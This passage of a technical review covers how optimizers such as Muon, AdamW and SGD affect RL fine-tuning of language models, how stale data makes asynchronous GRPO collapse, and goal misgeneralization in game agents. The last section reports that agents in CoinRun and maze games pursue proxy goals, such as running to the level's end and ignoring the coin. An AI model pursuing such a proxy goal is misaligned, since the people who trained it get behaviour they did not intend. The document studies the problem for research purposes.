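Updating all directions equally can also amplify noise. In *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on mathematics problems. Accuracy rose steadily with AdamW but collapsed to nearly zero with Muon. They attribute the collapse to GRPO's noisy gradients. Suppose a gradient matrix has one useful direction of strength 10 and 99 noisy ones of strength 1. The useful direction accounts for about half of the gradient's squared size. Muon makes all 100 directions equally strong, so the useful one accounts for only 1% of the update's squared size.

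In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026) found no such collapse. They also trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on mathematics, but tuned the learning rate for each optimizer and used three seeds. On a 500-problem test, accuracy rose from 51.2% to 77.8% with AdamW and to 78.2% with Muon. Combining Muon with GRPO therefore does not always cause a collapse on this model. Noise may still make Muon fragile when its steps are too large or badly scaled.

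The ratio between the best learning rates for Muon and AdamW varies between studies, so researchers can't convert one to the other with a fixed rule. Muon worked best at rates two to four times as high as AdamW's in the GRPO experiments by Zhao and colleagues, while *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found Muon's best rate to be about a third of AdamW's. Versions of Muon also scale their updates differently, so the same learning rate can produce different step sizes.

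A related method, on-policy distillation, trains a small model to match a larger model's token probabilities on the small model's own answers. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) reports that accuracy for this method was 1.3 points lower with Muon than with AdamW, using tuned learning rates and a single seed.

### What the models forget and memorise

Mukherjee et al., Ruan et al., and Fan et al. evaluated their RLVR models by accuracy or task success. A model can gain accuracy on mathematics while losing other abilities, so these results are weak evidence about the rest of its behaviour. None of the three groups tested models in situations where two possible goals conflict.

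Zhao and colleagues did measure forgetting after GRPO. They pretrained two models with 1.2 billion weights, one with AdamW and one with Muon, then trained each with both optimizers. The table shows how much their prediction loss on held-out pretraining text rose during GRPO:

| Pretraining optimizer | GRPO with AdamW | GRPO with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| Muon | 0.038 | 0.040 |

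The optimizer used for GRPO made little difference. Loss rose three to five times as much in the Muon-pretrained model whichever optimizer GRPO used, although the learning rates differed because the team tuned them separately. Average scores on six tests outside mathematics changed by at most one point for these models and for two Qwen3 models. This is the most direct evidence on forgetting under different RLVR optimizers, but it doesn't include SGD.

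#### Changing the optimizer before supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the choice of optimizer has a clearer effect on forgetting. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, pretrained small GPT-2 models with AdamW or Muon and fine-tuned them on mathematics, code or instruction following. For the same improvement on the new task, models forgot less when fine-tuned with the same optimizer used in pretraining. This is probably because optimizers leave different structures in the network. AdamW, for example, led to sparser activations than Muon, and updates that don't fit this structure may disturb more of what the model has already learned.

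Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, found that Muon also gave lower accuracy than Adam. They fine-tuned Llama 2-7B, which was pretrained with Adam, on mathematics. The model scored 61.7% on a mathematics test with Adam and 57.4% with Muon. It also forgot more with Muon, as its average on commonsense reasoning tests fell from 63.5% to 55.4%, compared with 56.8% with Adam.

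Zhao and colleagues also found that matching the optimizer between pretraining and fine-tuning reduced forgetting, but it didn't consistently improve test scores. They mixed AdamW and Muon updates in seven proportions at each stage and tested all 49 combinations. On Llama 2-7B, which was pretrained with AdamW, fine-tuning with Muon averaged 41.2% across six tests, compared with 38.2% for AdamW. Their findings on test performance may differ from those of Qu and colleagues because their fine-tuning data covered many kinds of task, while Qu and colleagues trained on one at a time.

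Optimizers may also differ in how readily they memorise. Liu and colleagues trained models on normal text mixed with sequences of shuffled tokens, which a model could learn only by rote. Given 128 tokens of a shuffled training sequence, models predicted the next token correctly 65% of the time after training with Muon, 56% with AdamW and 33% with SGD. On normal sequences the order was reversed, with 89% for Muon, 90% for AdamW and 93% for SGD. But the training loss also differed, at 1.14 for Muon, 1.44 for AdamW and 2.31 for SGD. A model memorises more as training progresses, so part of the difference in memorisation may reflect how far each run had got. These experiments are all supervised, and the results may not carry over to a model that learns from its own answers.

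### Few changed weights can still change behaviour a lot

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sparse changes may help explain why reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but the number of changed weights is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Suppose a model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 50% each. Changing one weight so that the score for "yes" rises by 5 increases its probability to more than 99%. Doubling every weight leading into a ReLU unit and halving every weight leading out of it changes many weights but leaves the network's output unchanged. The count also ignores how far each weight moved, and even 0.01% of Qwen3-8B's weights is about 800,000.

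The experiments also show that optimizers can change a model's weights by very different amounts and still reach similar performance. SGD and AdamW reached similar accuracy in RLVR while changing very different numbers of weights. When Qu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on code, the cosine distance from its pretrained weights was several times as large with Muon as with Adam, but accuracy differed by only about one point.

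Zhao and colleagues found that forgetting was more closely associated with how far the model's output probabilities had moved from those of the initial model, measured by KL divergence, than with the learning rate or the accumulated size of the weight changes. At the same learning rate, AdamW generally changed the output probabilities more than Muon did.

Whether SGD's sparse changes protect a model's other abilities is still unknown. In supervised experiments by Liu and colleagues, SGD caused significantly more forgetting than AdamW or Muon for the same improvement on the new task. To test this directly in RLVR, researchers could train copies of one model with SGD and AdamW to the same accuracy, then compare their KL divergence from the original and their scores on unrelated tasks.

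## Delayed data in reinforcement learning of language models

In reinforcement learning of language models, generating answers often takes more time than updating the weights. Answers in a batch vary widely in length, and in synchronous training every machine has to wait for the longest one. Asynchronous training removes this wait, as it did for IMPALA and OpenAI Five, but the learner then trains on answers from an older version of the model.

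This delay has made some runs collapse within a few dozen updates, while others kept improving on data up to 32 updates old. The learning rate, the corrections for old data, and the length of the runs each explain part of this difference.

### How an answer becomes stale

A model may take so long to write one answer that the learner updates the weights several times before it finishes. Many systems load the new weights partway through an answer, so different versions of the model write different parts of it. The system therefore has to record which version wrote each token and the probability that version assigned to it.

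In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) split an answer's average staleness into a part that builds up during generation and a part that builds up in the queue. Suppose an answer has $T$ tokens and version $v_t$ of the weights wrote token $t$. If the learner is at version $c$ when the answer is finished and at version $j$ when it trains on it, the average staleness is

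$$\bar{k} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c - v_t) \;+\; (j - c)$$

For example, versions 100, 101 and 102 of a model might each generate a third of a 9,000-token answer. The learner is at version 102 when the answer is complete, so the thirds are 2, 1 and 0 versions old, and the generation staleness is their average, 1. The learner trains on the answer at version 106, so waiting adds 4, for a total staleness of 5.

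Waiting staleness grows when the machines write answers faster than the learner can use them, because each update makes every answer in the queue one version older. Discarding the surplus solves this, but which answers are discarded can affect what the model learns. If the learner makes one update in the time it takes to write 1,000 tokens, a 16,000-token answer has a generation staleness of 7.5 before it enters the queue. A rule that discards the stalest answers would therefore mostly remove long ones, which often belong to harder problems.

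Li and colleagues designed a filter called PACE to reduce this bias. If the queue should hold 800 answers but holds 1,000, PACE's target rejection rate is one fifth. PACE counts waiting staleness in full, but counts generation staleness less if the newer weights still assign similar probabilities to the text already written. With Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, PACE performed as well as synchronous training while using 47.1% less GPU time.

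### Collapse at delays of 8, 16 and 32 updates

In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) tested how delay affects training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on MATH, a set of competition problems, using answers generated by weights that were 0, 8, 16 or 32 updates old and keeping all other settings the same. Training without delay was stable. With a delay of 8, the model improved until about update 220 and then collapsed, meaning that its reward and accuracy both dropped suddenly by a large amount and didn't recover. It collapsed around update 150 with a delay of 16, and around update 130 with a delay of 32.

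They also trained four models on a larger set of mathematics problems and measured average accuracy on seven tests. GAC, short for Gradient Alignment Control, is their remedy:

| Model | No delay | Delay of 16, plain GRPO | Delay of 16, GAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% | 21.4% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.9% | 32.9% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.4% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% | 48.0% | 53.7% |

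Delay thus lowered accuracy for every model, and GAC recovered nearly all of the loss.

### Why old answers can cause a collapse

#### A few answers dominate the update

One explanation is that small differences in the importance weights multiply over a long answer, as they do over a long game trajectory, because the weight of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' weights. If the learner gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 0.5% higher than the old version did, the answer's weight is about 147. If each probability is 0.5% lower, the weight is about 0.007.

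Capping the weights, as V-trace does, limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. Suppose a batch has eight answers, one with a weight of 8 and seven with a weight of 0.1. Their effective sample size is

$$\frac{(8 + 7 \times 0.1)^2}{8^2 + 7 \times 0.1^2} \approx 1.2$$

The learner makes an update from eight answers, but nearly all of it depends on one.

In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed this in a run with Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at a delay of 10 updates. They capped the weight of each answer at 8, the setting that had delayed collapse longest among the clipping and masking methods they tried. The effective sample size declined and then plunged, the learner's policy moved far from the one that generated the answers, and reward and accuracy dropped sharply.

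The VCPO method scales the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the effective sample size. If the effective share of a batch falls from 90% to 10%, the learning rate falls to a third of its previous value. VCPO also subtracts from the rewards a baseline that minimises the noise in the weighted gradient.

#### Successive updates reinforce each other

Xu and colleagues propose a different explanation, in which old data keep pushing the model in the same direction. As with the game agent firing at a wall, the learner keeps correcting a mistake it now rarely makes but that is still common in the old answers. The next batch comes from similarly old weights, so it pushes the model the same way again.

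To put this in symbols, let $\theta$ be the learner's current weights and $\phi$ the weights that wrote the answers. The gradient from old answers is roughly the gradient from fresh ones plus an error

$$b \approx B\,(\theta - \phi)$$

where the matrix $B$ describes how the gradient responds to the gap between the two sets of weights. This gap is the sum of the recent updates. If the error points in the same direction as the gap, the next update widens the gap and makes the next error larger. The direction matters a great deal for how far the weights travel: a hundred steps of length 1 lead to a distance of 100 if they all point the same way, but only 10 if they are at right angles to one another.

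The team measured the cosine between successive gradients. Without delay, it stayed close to zero. With a delay of 8, it spiked around update 180, about 40 updates before the collapse. With a delay of 16, it began to rise by update 80, about 70 updates before the collapse.

GAC leaves the gradient alone when this cosine is at most 0.05, shrinks the part that points along the previous gradient when the cosine is between 0.05 and 0.3, and skips the update from 0.3 upwards. At a cosine of 0.2, for example, it cuts the aligned part to a quarter. This shortens the gradient by only about 2%, so smaller steps probably don't explain the benefit of these corrections. Skipped updates are a more serious alternative explanation, because skipping updates slows the policy's change whatever their direction. A control run that skipped equally many updates at random would help to show whether the benefit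 comes from this slowdown or from acting on the cosine.

The two explanations imply different values for the cosine between successive gradients. If a few random answers dominated every update, those gradients should point in unrelated directions and the cosine should be low. Each explanation may still be right for the runs it came from. Huang and colleagues weighted whole answers, which creates noise, while the plain GRPO runs relied on PPO's clip and so left more of the error in place. Measuring effective sample size and gradient cosine in the same runs would show which changes first.

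### A longer interval needs a lower learning rate

The Dota 2 experiments left open whether a lower learning rate would make a delay less harmful. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this for language models in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and 3B on MATH with AdamW and copied the learner's weights to the answer-writing machines every $S$ updates. Staleness therefore rises from 0 to $S-1$ and then starts again from 0. For both models, they recorded these collapse times, in updates:

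| Learning rate | $S = 8$ | $S = 16$ | $S = 32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | Stable | 160 | 160 |
| $10^{-7}$ | Stable | Stable | 320 |

Every stable run has a product of interval and learning rate of at most $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$, and every run that collapsed has a product of at least $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$. The largest stable learning rate $\eta_{\max}$ is therefore roughly

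$$\eta_{\max} \approx \frac{C}{S}$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on the model and the training setup.

For example, an interval of 8 was stable at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-7}$. An interval of 32 is four times as long, so the rule gives a quarter of that rate, $5 \times 10^{-8}$. The 3B model was stable at this lower rate for about 1,400 updates. It was also stable at $8 \times 10^{-8}$ but collapsed at $10^{-7}$.

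The factor of four is approximate. The highest stable rate lies between $2 \times 10^{-7}$ and $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for an interval of 8, and between $8 \times 10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$ for an interval of 32, so the ratio could be anything from 2 to about 6. Testing an interval of 8 at $3 \times 10^{-7}$ and $4 \times 10^{-7}$ would narrow this range.

#### How the optimizer comes in

AdamW's step size could explain the rule. Over 8 updates at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-7}$, or 32 updates at $5 \times 10^{-8}$, a weight with a steady gradient can move about $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ away from the value used by the machines that generate answers. The rule therefore fits the idea that the harm from delay depends on how far the weights move, not just on the number of updates.

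If distance is what matters, the constant $C$ should differ between optimizers. Muon, for example, took larger steps than AdamW in the household tasks that Ruan and colleagues studied, so it might need more frequent copying at those settings. Song and colleagues used only AdamW, so they did not test this prediction.

Following the rule can also slow learning, because at a quarter of the learning rate the model may need about four times as many updates to change by the same amount. A longer interval is worthwhile only if it makes each update much faster, and Xu and colleagues note that most systems gain little further speed beyond a delay of 16.

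#### Delayed collapse can look like stability

A lower learning rate can postpone a collapse without preventing it. In the table, the collapse time multiplied by the learning rate is always $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$. With an interval of 32, cutting the rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ postpones the collapse from update 32 to update 320, so the second run would look stable if it were stopped after 200 updates. At $8 \times 10^{-8}$, the same product would put the collapse at update 400, but the model trained past that point without collapsing.

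The numbers match exactly partly because the team dates each collapse by the first copied version that shows it, so with an interval of 32 the recorded time is always a multiple of 32. Most settings also had just one seed, although three seeds gave identical collapse times for the 3B model at an interval of 32.

The results differ from the earlier ones in two ways. In the Llama runs, a longer interval didn't make the collapse happen sooner, while Qwen3-1.7B collapsed at update 220 with a delay of 8 and at update 130 with a delay of 32. Rounding to the nearest copy hides small differences, but probably not one of that size. The cosine also gave little warning close to the boundary. At an interval of 32 and a rate of $10^{-7}$, it first fell towards the level of a stable run and rose again only near the collapse.

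Song and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B at an interval of 16. It took twice as long to collapse as the Llama models, but its collapse time was again inversely proportional to the learning rate, so the rule may carry over between models better than its constants do.

### Runs that tolerated old data

The clearest counterexample is a large run at Apple, described in *RLAX* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a training system of that name. The team trained QwQ-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, on programming problems. The machines that generated answers fetched new weights every 16 versions, and the learner accepted answers up to 16 versions old in one setting and up to 32 in the other. Reward per update rose about equally in both settings, but the looser limit cut the average time per update from 75 to 45 seconds. In the main run, the share of new problems that the model solved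 within eight attempts rose by 12.8% in less than 13 hours, which is enough time for about 1,000 updates at 45 seconds each.

This shows that a limit of 32 versions need not cause a collapse, even over a fairly long run. Delay could still be harmful, because both settings used old data and the comparison didn't include a run without delay. The limits are also maximums, and RLAX gives priority to the newest answers available, so the typical answer may have been much newer than the limit required. A delay of 32 doesn't by itself put the run above the stability boundary, because the boundary also depends on the learning rate.

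RLAX removes another source of error that is easily mistaken for delay. The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model add numbers in different orders, so with 16-bit numbers they compute slightly different probabilities even when the weights are identical. RLAX recalculates the old probabilities with software that matches the training software. Without this step, the differences in probability spiked suddenly, and the spikes coincided with unstable learning.

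In *Stale but Stable*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) separate the two sources. Let $\pi_{\text{new}}$ be the learner's current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the policy that the training software calculates from the old weights, and $\mu$ the policy that actually wrote the token. Then

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\mu} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}} + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu}$$

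The first term on the right comes from delay, and the second comes from differences between the two programs. The second term can be large in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few parts of the network, because a small numerical difference may change which parts the token goes through.

Yang and colleagues trained such a model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with delays of 1 and 8. At a delay of 1, its test score stayed near 0.30. At a delay of 8, it reached about 0.34, then fell to about 0.14 by update 449, so a shorter experiment could have favoured the longer delay. Their remedy tightens PPO's clip for the tenth of tokens whose probabilities have changed most. They combined it with a method that repeats the original choice of network parts. The best score during training on a mathematics competition was then 35.8% at a delay of 1 and 34.8% at a delay of 8, but these best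 scores don't rule out a later decline.

The methods reported to be stable with the oldest data all change the update. Huang and colleagues report stable training with VCPO at delays of up to 128 updates, on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. On a multi-step tool-use task, VCPO took about 42 hours to match the best accuracy of synchronous training, which took 105 hours. An otherwise similar run with capped importance weights collapsed at a delay of 2. GAC remained stable at a delay of 32.

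| Study | Model | Treatment of old answers | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | GRPO | 8 to 32 | Collapse after 130 to 220 updates |
| Song and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | GRPO, learning rate of $8 \times 10^{-8}$ or less | Up to 31 | No collapse in about 1,400 updates |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Capped importance weights | 10 | Collapse |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | DAPO, a variant of GRPO | Up to 8 | Slower early learning in the first 400 updates |
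| Zhou and colleagues | QwQ-32B | Recalculated probabilities | Up to 32 | Reward rises |

Model size might contribute to the difference, since the run that best tolerated delay used the largest model in the table. Zhou and colleagues also found that a high delay slowed learning in a 3-billion-weight model, but they trained it on only 10 examples. Size alone doesn't protect a model, though, because Qwen3-30B-A3B has almost as many weights as QwQ-32B and still deteriorated at a delay of 8.

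### Setup faults that changed a comparison

Mistakes in the training code can also make one treatment of old data look better than another. In *Probe the Harness*, Pan (2026) describes four such mistakes in his own experiments. He was comparing a new method, SAN, with ordinary PPO clipping and truncated importance sampling, which caps the importance weights. SAN gives less weight to tokens to which the learner assigns unusually low probability, and it doesn't use the old probabilities. He trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on school mathematics problems, mostly for 100 updates. SAN outperformed both other methods in the original experiments.

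| Fault | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|
| PPO's clip compared the learner with itself instead of with the version that wrote the answers | The clip never acted, so the PPO runs had no correction for delay |
| The random seed for the order of problems didn't reach the runs with truncated weights | Three runs that should have used different orders used the same one |
| A queue supplied the same first batch for 33 updates | Truncated weights failed because of repeated data, although the data had the intended age |
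| The code for two variants of SAN didn't match their equations | Differences between variants had two possible causes |

The clip fault could make a broken run look normal. The software calculated the "old" probabilities from the learner's current weights at the start of each update. With one update per batch, the ratio of new to old probabilities was therefore always exactly 1, and the share of clipped tokens was zero in all 21 affected runs. When the answer-writing model received new weights only every 96 updates, accuracy in these runs fell from over 70% to between 10% and 28%. Runs with truncated importance weights ended at 76% to 79%, about the same as the SAN variant that Pan tested with the same three seeds.

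Fixing the seeds nearly closed the gap at an interval of 64, leaving an average difference of 0.9 points, and truncated weights did better on one of the three seeds. In a separate single-GPU program, fixing the queue raised the final reward with truncated weights from about 0 to 0.70, but SAN still led by 7 to 10 points in accuracy.

Pan recommends seven checks:

1. Log the probability ratio against the model version that actually wrote the answers.
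2. Print the final settings of every run, including the seed.
3. Record which batch each update uses, as well as its age.
4. Test the code for each loss against its equation on a fixed input.
5. Find out where each baseline method starts to fail when it runs as intended.
6. Compare methods seed by seed.
7. Read the code and logs against every claim in the paper.

The first check also matters for the collapse studies. Xu et al. and Song et al. both used the verl software package, and the scaling study also made one update per batch. Their equations compare the learner's probabilities with those of the version that wrote the answers. If the code instead recalculated the old probabilities with the learner's weights, the clip was inactive and the scaling rule describes GRPO without any correction. A log of the ratios would show whether this happened.

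The correction experiments also show that the constants carry over poorly between setups. With an interval of 64 and a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$, GRPO without correction ended at 74% to 78% accuracy after 100 updates, even though the product of interval and learning rate was 40 times the value at which the Llama models collapsed. The problems were easier and the batches much smaller than in the scaling study, and either difference could matter. Training length may matter too, as accuracy in a single run of 300 updates at this interval peaked at 82% and ended at 72%. The good results for truncated weights at an interval of 96 also come from a short test, because the answer-writing model received new parameters only once in 100 updates.

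### Equal accuracy with and without delay

The main measures in these experiments were reward, accuracy and whether training collapsed. Several experiments also tracked effective sample size, gradient cosine or the distance between policies to explain the collapse. None of the comparisons above includes entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. They also don't examine whether models trained with and without delay behave differently when they are equally accurate.

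The Qwen3-8B models that Xu and colleagues trained would suit such a comparison. The model trained without delay averaged 53.8%, and the one trained with a delay of 16 and GAC averaged 53.7%. Their scores on individual tests differed by up to 2.7 points in either direction, which could be chance. However, only the delayed model used GAC, so the update rules also differed. A cleaner test would be to train one model with an interval of 1 and another with an interval of 32, both with plain GRPO at $5 \times 10^{-8}$, and stop them at the same accuracy.

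The two models may differ in answer length, because a system that discards the oldest answers removes more of the long ones. The delayed model may therefore learn less from problems that need long reasoning. Researchers could compare the length of the two models' answers, the variety of their solutions and how often they give up on hard problems. They would also have to train the delayed model with and without discarding, to separate the effect of old answers from the effect of missing ones.

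## Which goal an agent learns when training cannot tell two goals apart

If two goals require the same actions throughout training, an agent earns the same reward whichever one it pursues. The difference appears only later, in situations where the goals conflict. Experiments with games and mazes show that the choice of training levels affects which goal an agent ends up pursuing, and that agents trained on the same kind of level can still pursue different goals. Much less is known about whether the optimizer or the distributed setup also affects this. The closest evidence on optimizers comes from supervised networks.

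### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a game with randomly generated levels, the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else gives a reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

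An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident, so the team worked out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. The trained agents hit the visible coin more often than that, so the coin had some influence on them.

When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents missed the coin far less often in the tests, and raising that percentage reduced misses further. This is an effect of the task, because only the levels changed and the training method stayed the same. A small change to the levels isn't always enough. In a maze game, agents trained with a piece of cheese in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Placing the cheese at varied spots around the corner during training helped, but agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Heading for the corner still works fairly well when the cheese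 is nearby, while running to the end of a CoinRun level can miss a randomly placed coin.

#### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

An agent that misses the coin may be pursuing something else or may simply be lost. Langosco and colleagues separate these cases by comparing two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the agent's path through the level:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

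The first, $p_{\text{agt}}$, is the probability of the path if the agent is trying to maximise some reward function $R$. The second is its probability if the agent is a "device" that follows a fixed rule $d$ without aiming at anything. The weights $\eta$ represent how plausible each reward function or rule is beforehand. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger on average than the second probability.

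The team tested this definition on artificial paths through a 20-by-20 grid. For paths that led straight to where the goal used to be, the negative log probability was 14.1 under the first explanation and 30 under the second, the device, so the first fits much better. For paths that mostly wandered at random, the values were 72 and 69, so the device fits slightly better. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger games, so in CoinRun the evidence for a "move right" goal comes from watching the agents play.

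PPO's policy and value networks learned different proxies. The value network gave high estimates near the end of a level, whether or not a coin was visible. When the end wall was permeable, the agent walked through it in all 114 cases, even though the value estimate was highest just before the wall. The policy had apparently learned to move right, while the value network had learned to assign high value to being next to the wall. The two networks share most of their layers and learn from the same games with the same optimizer, so the data and optimizer alone don't determine the proxy.

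Langosco and colleagues expect that whether an agent learns a goal or its proxy depends mostly on the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm, meaning the kinds of solution they tend to reach when several fit the data. The optimizer could be one source of such a bias, as Pascanu and colleagues argue for neural networks in general. But Langosco and colleagues trained all their agents with Adam and the same arrangement of 256 parallel environments, so their experiments don't test whether either affects which goal an agent learns.

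### When rare levels are enough

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) showed that ordinary training may fail to separate two goals if they conflict in too few levels. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels in which the goals conflict, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that always follows the proxy goal loses return only in those levels, so its average return is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. If training counts as successful when the average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, this agent can qualify when $\alpha \le \varepsilon$.

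For example, the proxy can survive if the goals conflict in 2% of levels and the tolerance is 3%. The theorem doesn't imply that it will survive, so the large improvement in CoinRun at 2% is compatible with the theorem.

The proposed remedy trains on the levels where the agent does worst compared with what was possible. This shortfall is called regret. For a policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ it is

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

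where $V$ is the expected return. Suppose following the proxy costs 0.8 in each level where the goals conflict. If these are 2% of the levels, the average loss is only 0.016. An adversary that picks levels to maximise regret would serve only those levels, and the loss would be 0.8. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret, its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mix of levels.

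In the grid-world experiments, ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels produced goal misgeneralization. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy the theory requires. The approach also needs a correct reward in the levels where the goals conflict, and a way to generate those levels. It changes the training objective and how levels are selected but leaves the optimizer unchanged.

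The optimizer could still affect which goal the agent learns by changing $\varepsilon$. In the example, pursuing the proxy gives a return 1.6% below the best, so an optimizer that gets within 1% of the best return rules out the proxy, while one that only gets within 3% does not. A better optimizer can't rule out the proxy when no training level separates the two goals, as in the original CoinRun experiment, because pursuing the proxy then gives the best return too.

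### A thousand agents with different random seeds

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 test levels, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. The game shrinks each image before the agent gets it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that this erased the line in about half of the levels they checked and the gem in only a fifth. In many levels the agent may have had only one visible object to go to, which weakens the evidence that it preferred colour to shape.

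They built a simpler version with a 5-by-5 maze, no dead ends and objects that stay visible. Colours were pure, with each of the red, green and blue channels either fully on or fully off. Training took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor, down from 40 hours, which made it practical to train over 1,000 agents, in five batches of 100 and one of 512. Within a batch, only the random seed differed.

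The tests worked as follows:

1. Place two objects in a maze, neither of which has to match the one from training.
2. Run every agent on the same 1,000 levels that it never trained on.
3. Count how often it reaches each object first.
4. Record the average number of steps, to check that it can still find its way. A trained agent needs about 4 and a random one 96.

An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident in about 20% of levels, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek treated a share of 80% as a full preference.

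| Trained to reach | Background | Agents | Choice in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line | Textured | 100 | Red line or yellow gem | Most strongly prefer the gem |
| Yellow line | Textured | 100 (the same) | Green line or yellow gem | Many prefer the line, others the gem |
| Yellow line | Black | 100 | Red line or green line | Roughly even split, many with no strong preference |
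| Red line | Black | 100 | Yellow line or red gem | Roughly even split |
| White line | Black | 512 | Yellow line or white gem | One capable agent strongly prefers the gem |

The remaining 200 agents trained on grey backgrounds, where many more lost some of their ability to find the objects.

#### The colour-channel explanation

Yellow consists of red and green light, so an agent can find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. Both work equally well in training, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek argue that the choice between them is arbitrary. On a black background, an agent that relies on the green channel can't detect a red line, so it should choose a green line or a yellow gem over a red line. Choosing the gem would look like a preference for colour over shape, although the agent may only be going to the object it can detect.

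To test this, they compared the two preferences across the 100 agents trained on a yellow line with a black background. Agents that more strongly preferred green lines to red lines also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second ($R^2 = 0.56$), which is good evidence that channels matter but leaves much of the variation unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about shape as well.

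A red line on black shows up in only one channel, so agents trained on it had no choice of which channel to use. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no goal misgeneralization here, but about half of the agents went for the red gem and half for the yellow line. They do not explain this result.

#### One agent in 512

A white line is visible in all three color channels, which gives a network more ways to detect it. Of the 512 agents trained with a white line, only one navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. It was tested on 1,000 levels, so its preference is too strong to be explained by chance in the testing. It is much less certain how common such agents are, because one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. The team also looked for outliers in 11 different tests, which made them likely to find some unusual agent.

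Studies that compare training methods often use five or ten seeds. If one agent in 512 has an unusual goal, a sample of ten has only a 2% chance of including such an agent. Small samples also make common differences between seeds easy to mistake for effects of the optimizer. If half of all agents prefer red lines and half prefer green ones, whatever the optimizer, a comparison of one Adam agent with one SGD agent would find different preferences half the time.

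The seed determined both the initial weights and the training levels, so the study doesn't show which of the two caused the differences. Differences caused by the initial weights would be a training effect, while differences caused by the particular levels would be closer to a task effect, even though all the levels came from the same generator. Training some agents with different initial weights on the same levels, and others with the same initial weights on different levels, would separate the two.

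### What optimizers do to the choice of features

A literature search found no experiment that varies only the optimizer and then tests which goal an agent pursues. It also found none that varies only the distributed training setup, but there was no separate search for these, so one may exist.

The closest evidence comes from work on spurious features in supervised learning. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere, much as the end of the level predicts the coin's location in training. Researchers can train the same network on the same data with two optimizers, then test both versions on examples where the spurious feature and the real one predict different labels.

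#### Adam and SGD

In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that SGD tends towards simple solutions and that Adam is less prone to this. They analyze a small network that separates two classes of points on a plane. One class forms a cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the other. The horizontal position alone separates the classes fairly well, and gradient descent learns to use only that. A simplified Adam keeps only the sign of each gradient, so weak gradients count as much as strong ones. It learns to use both coordinates and draws a bent boundary that is closer to the best possible one. The proof assumes unlimited data and a simplified loss, but the team found the same pattern in experiments with finite data.

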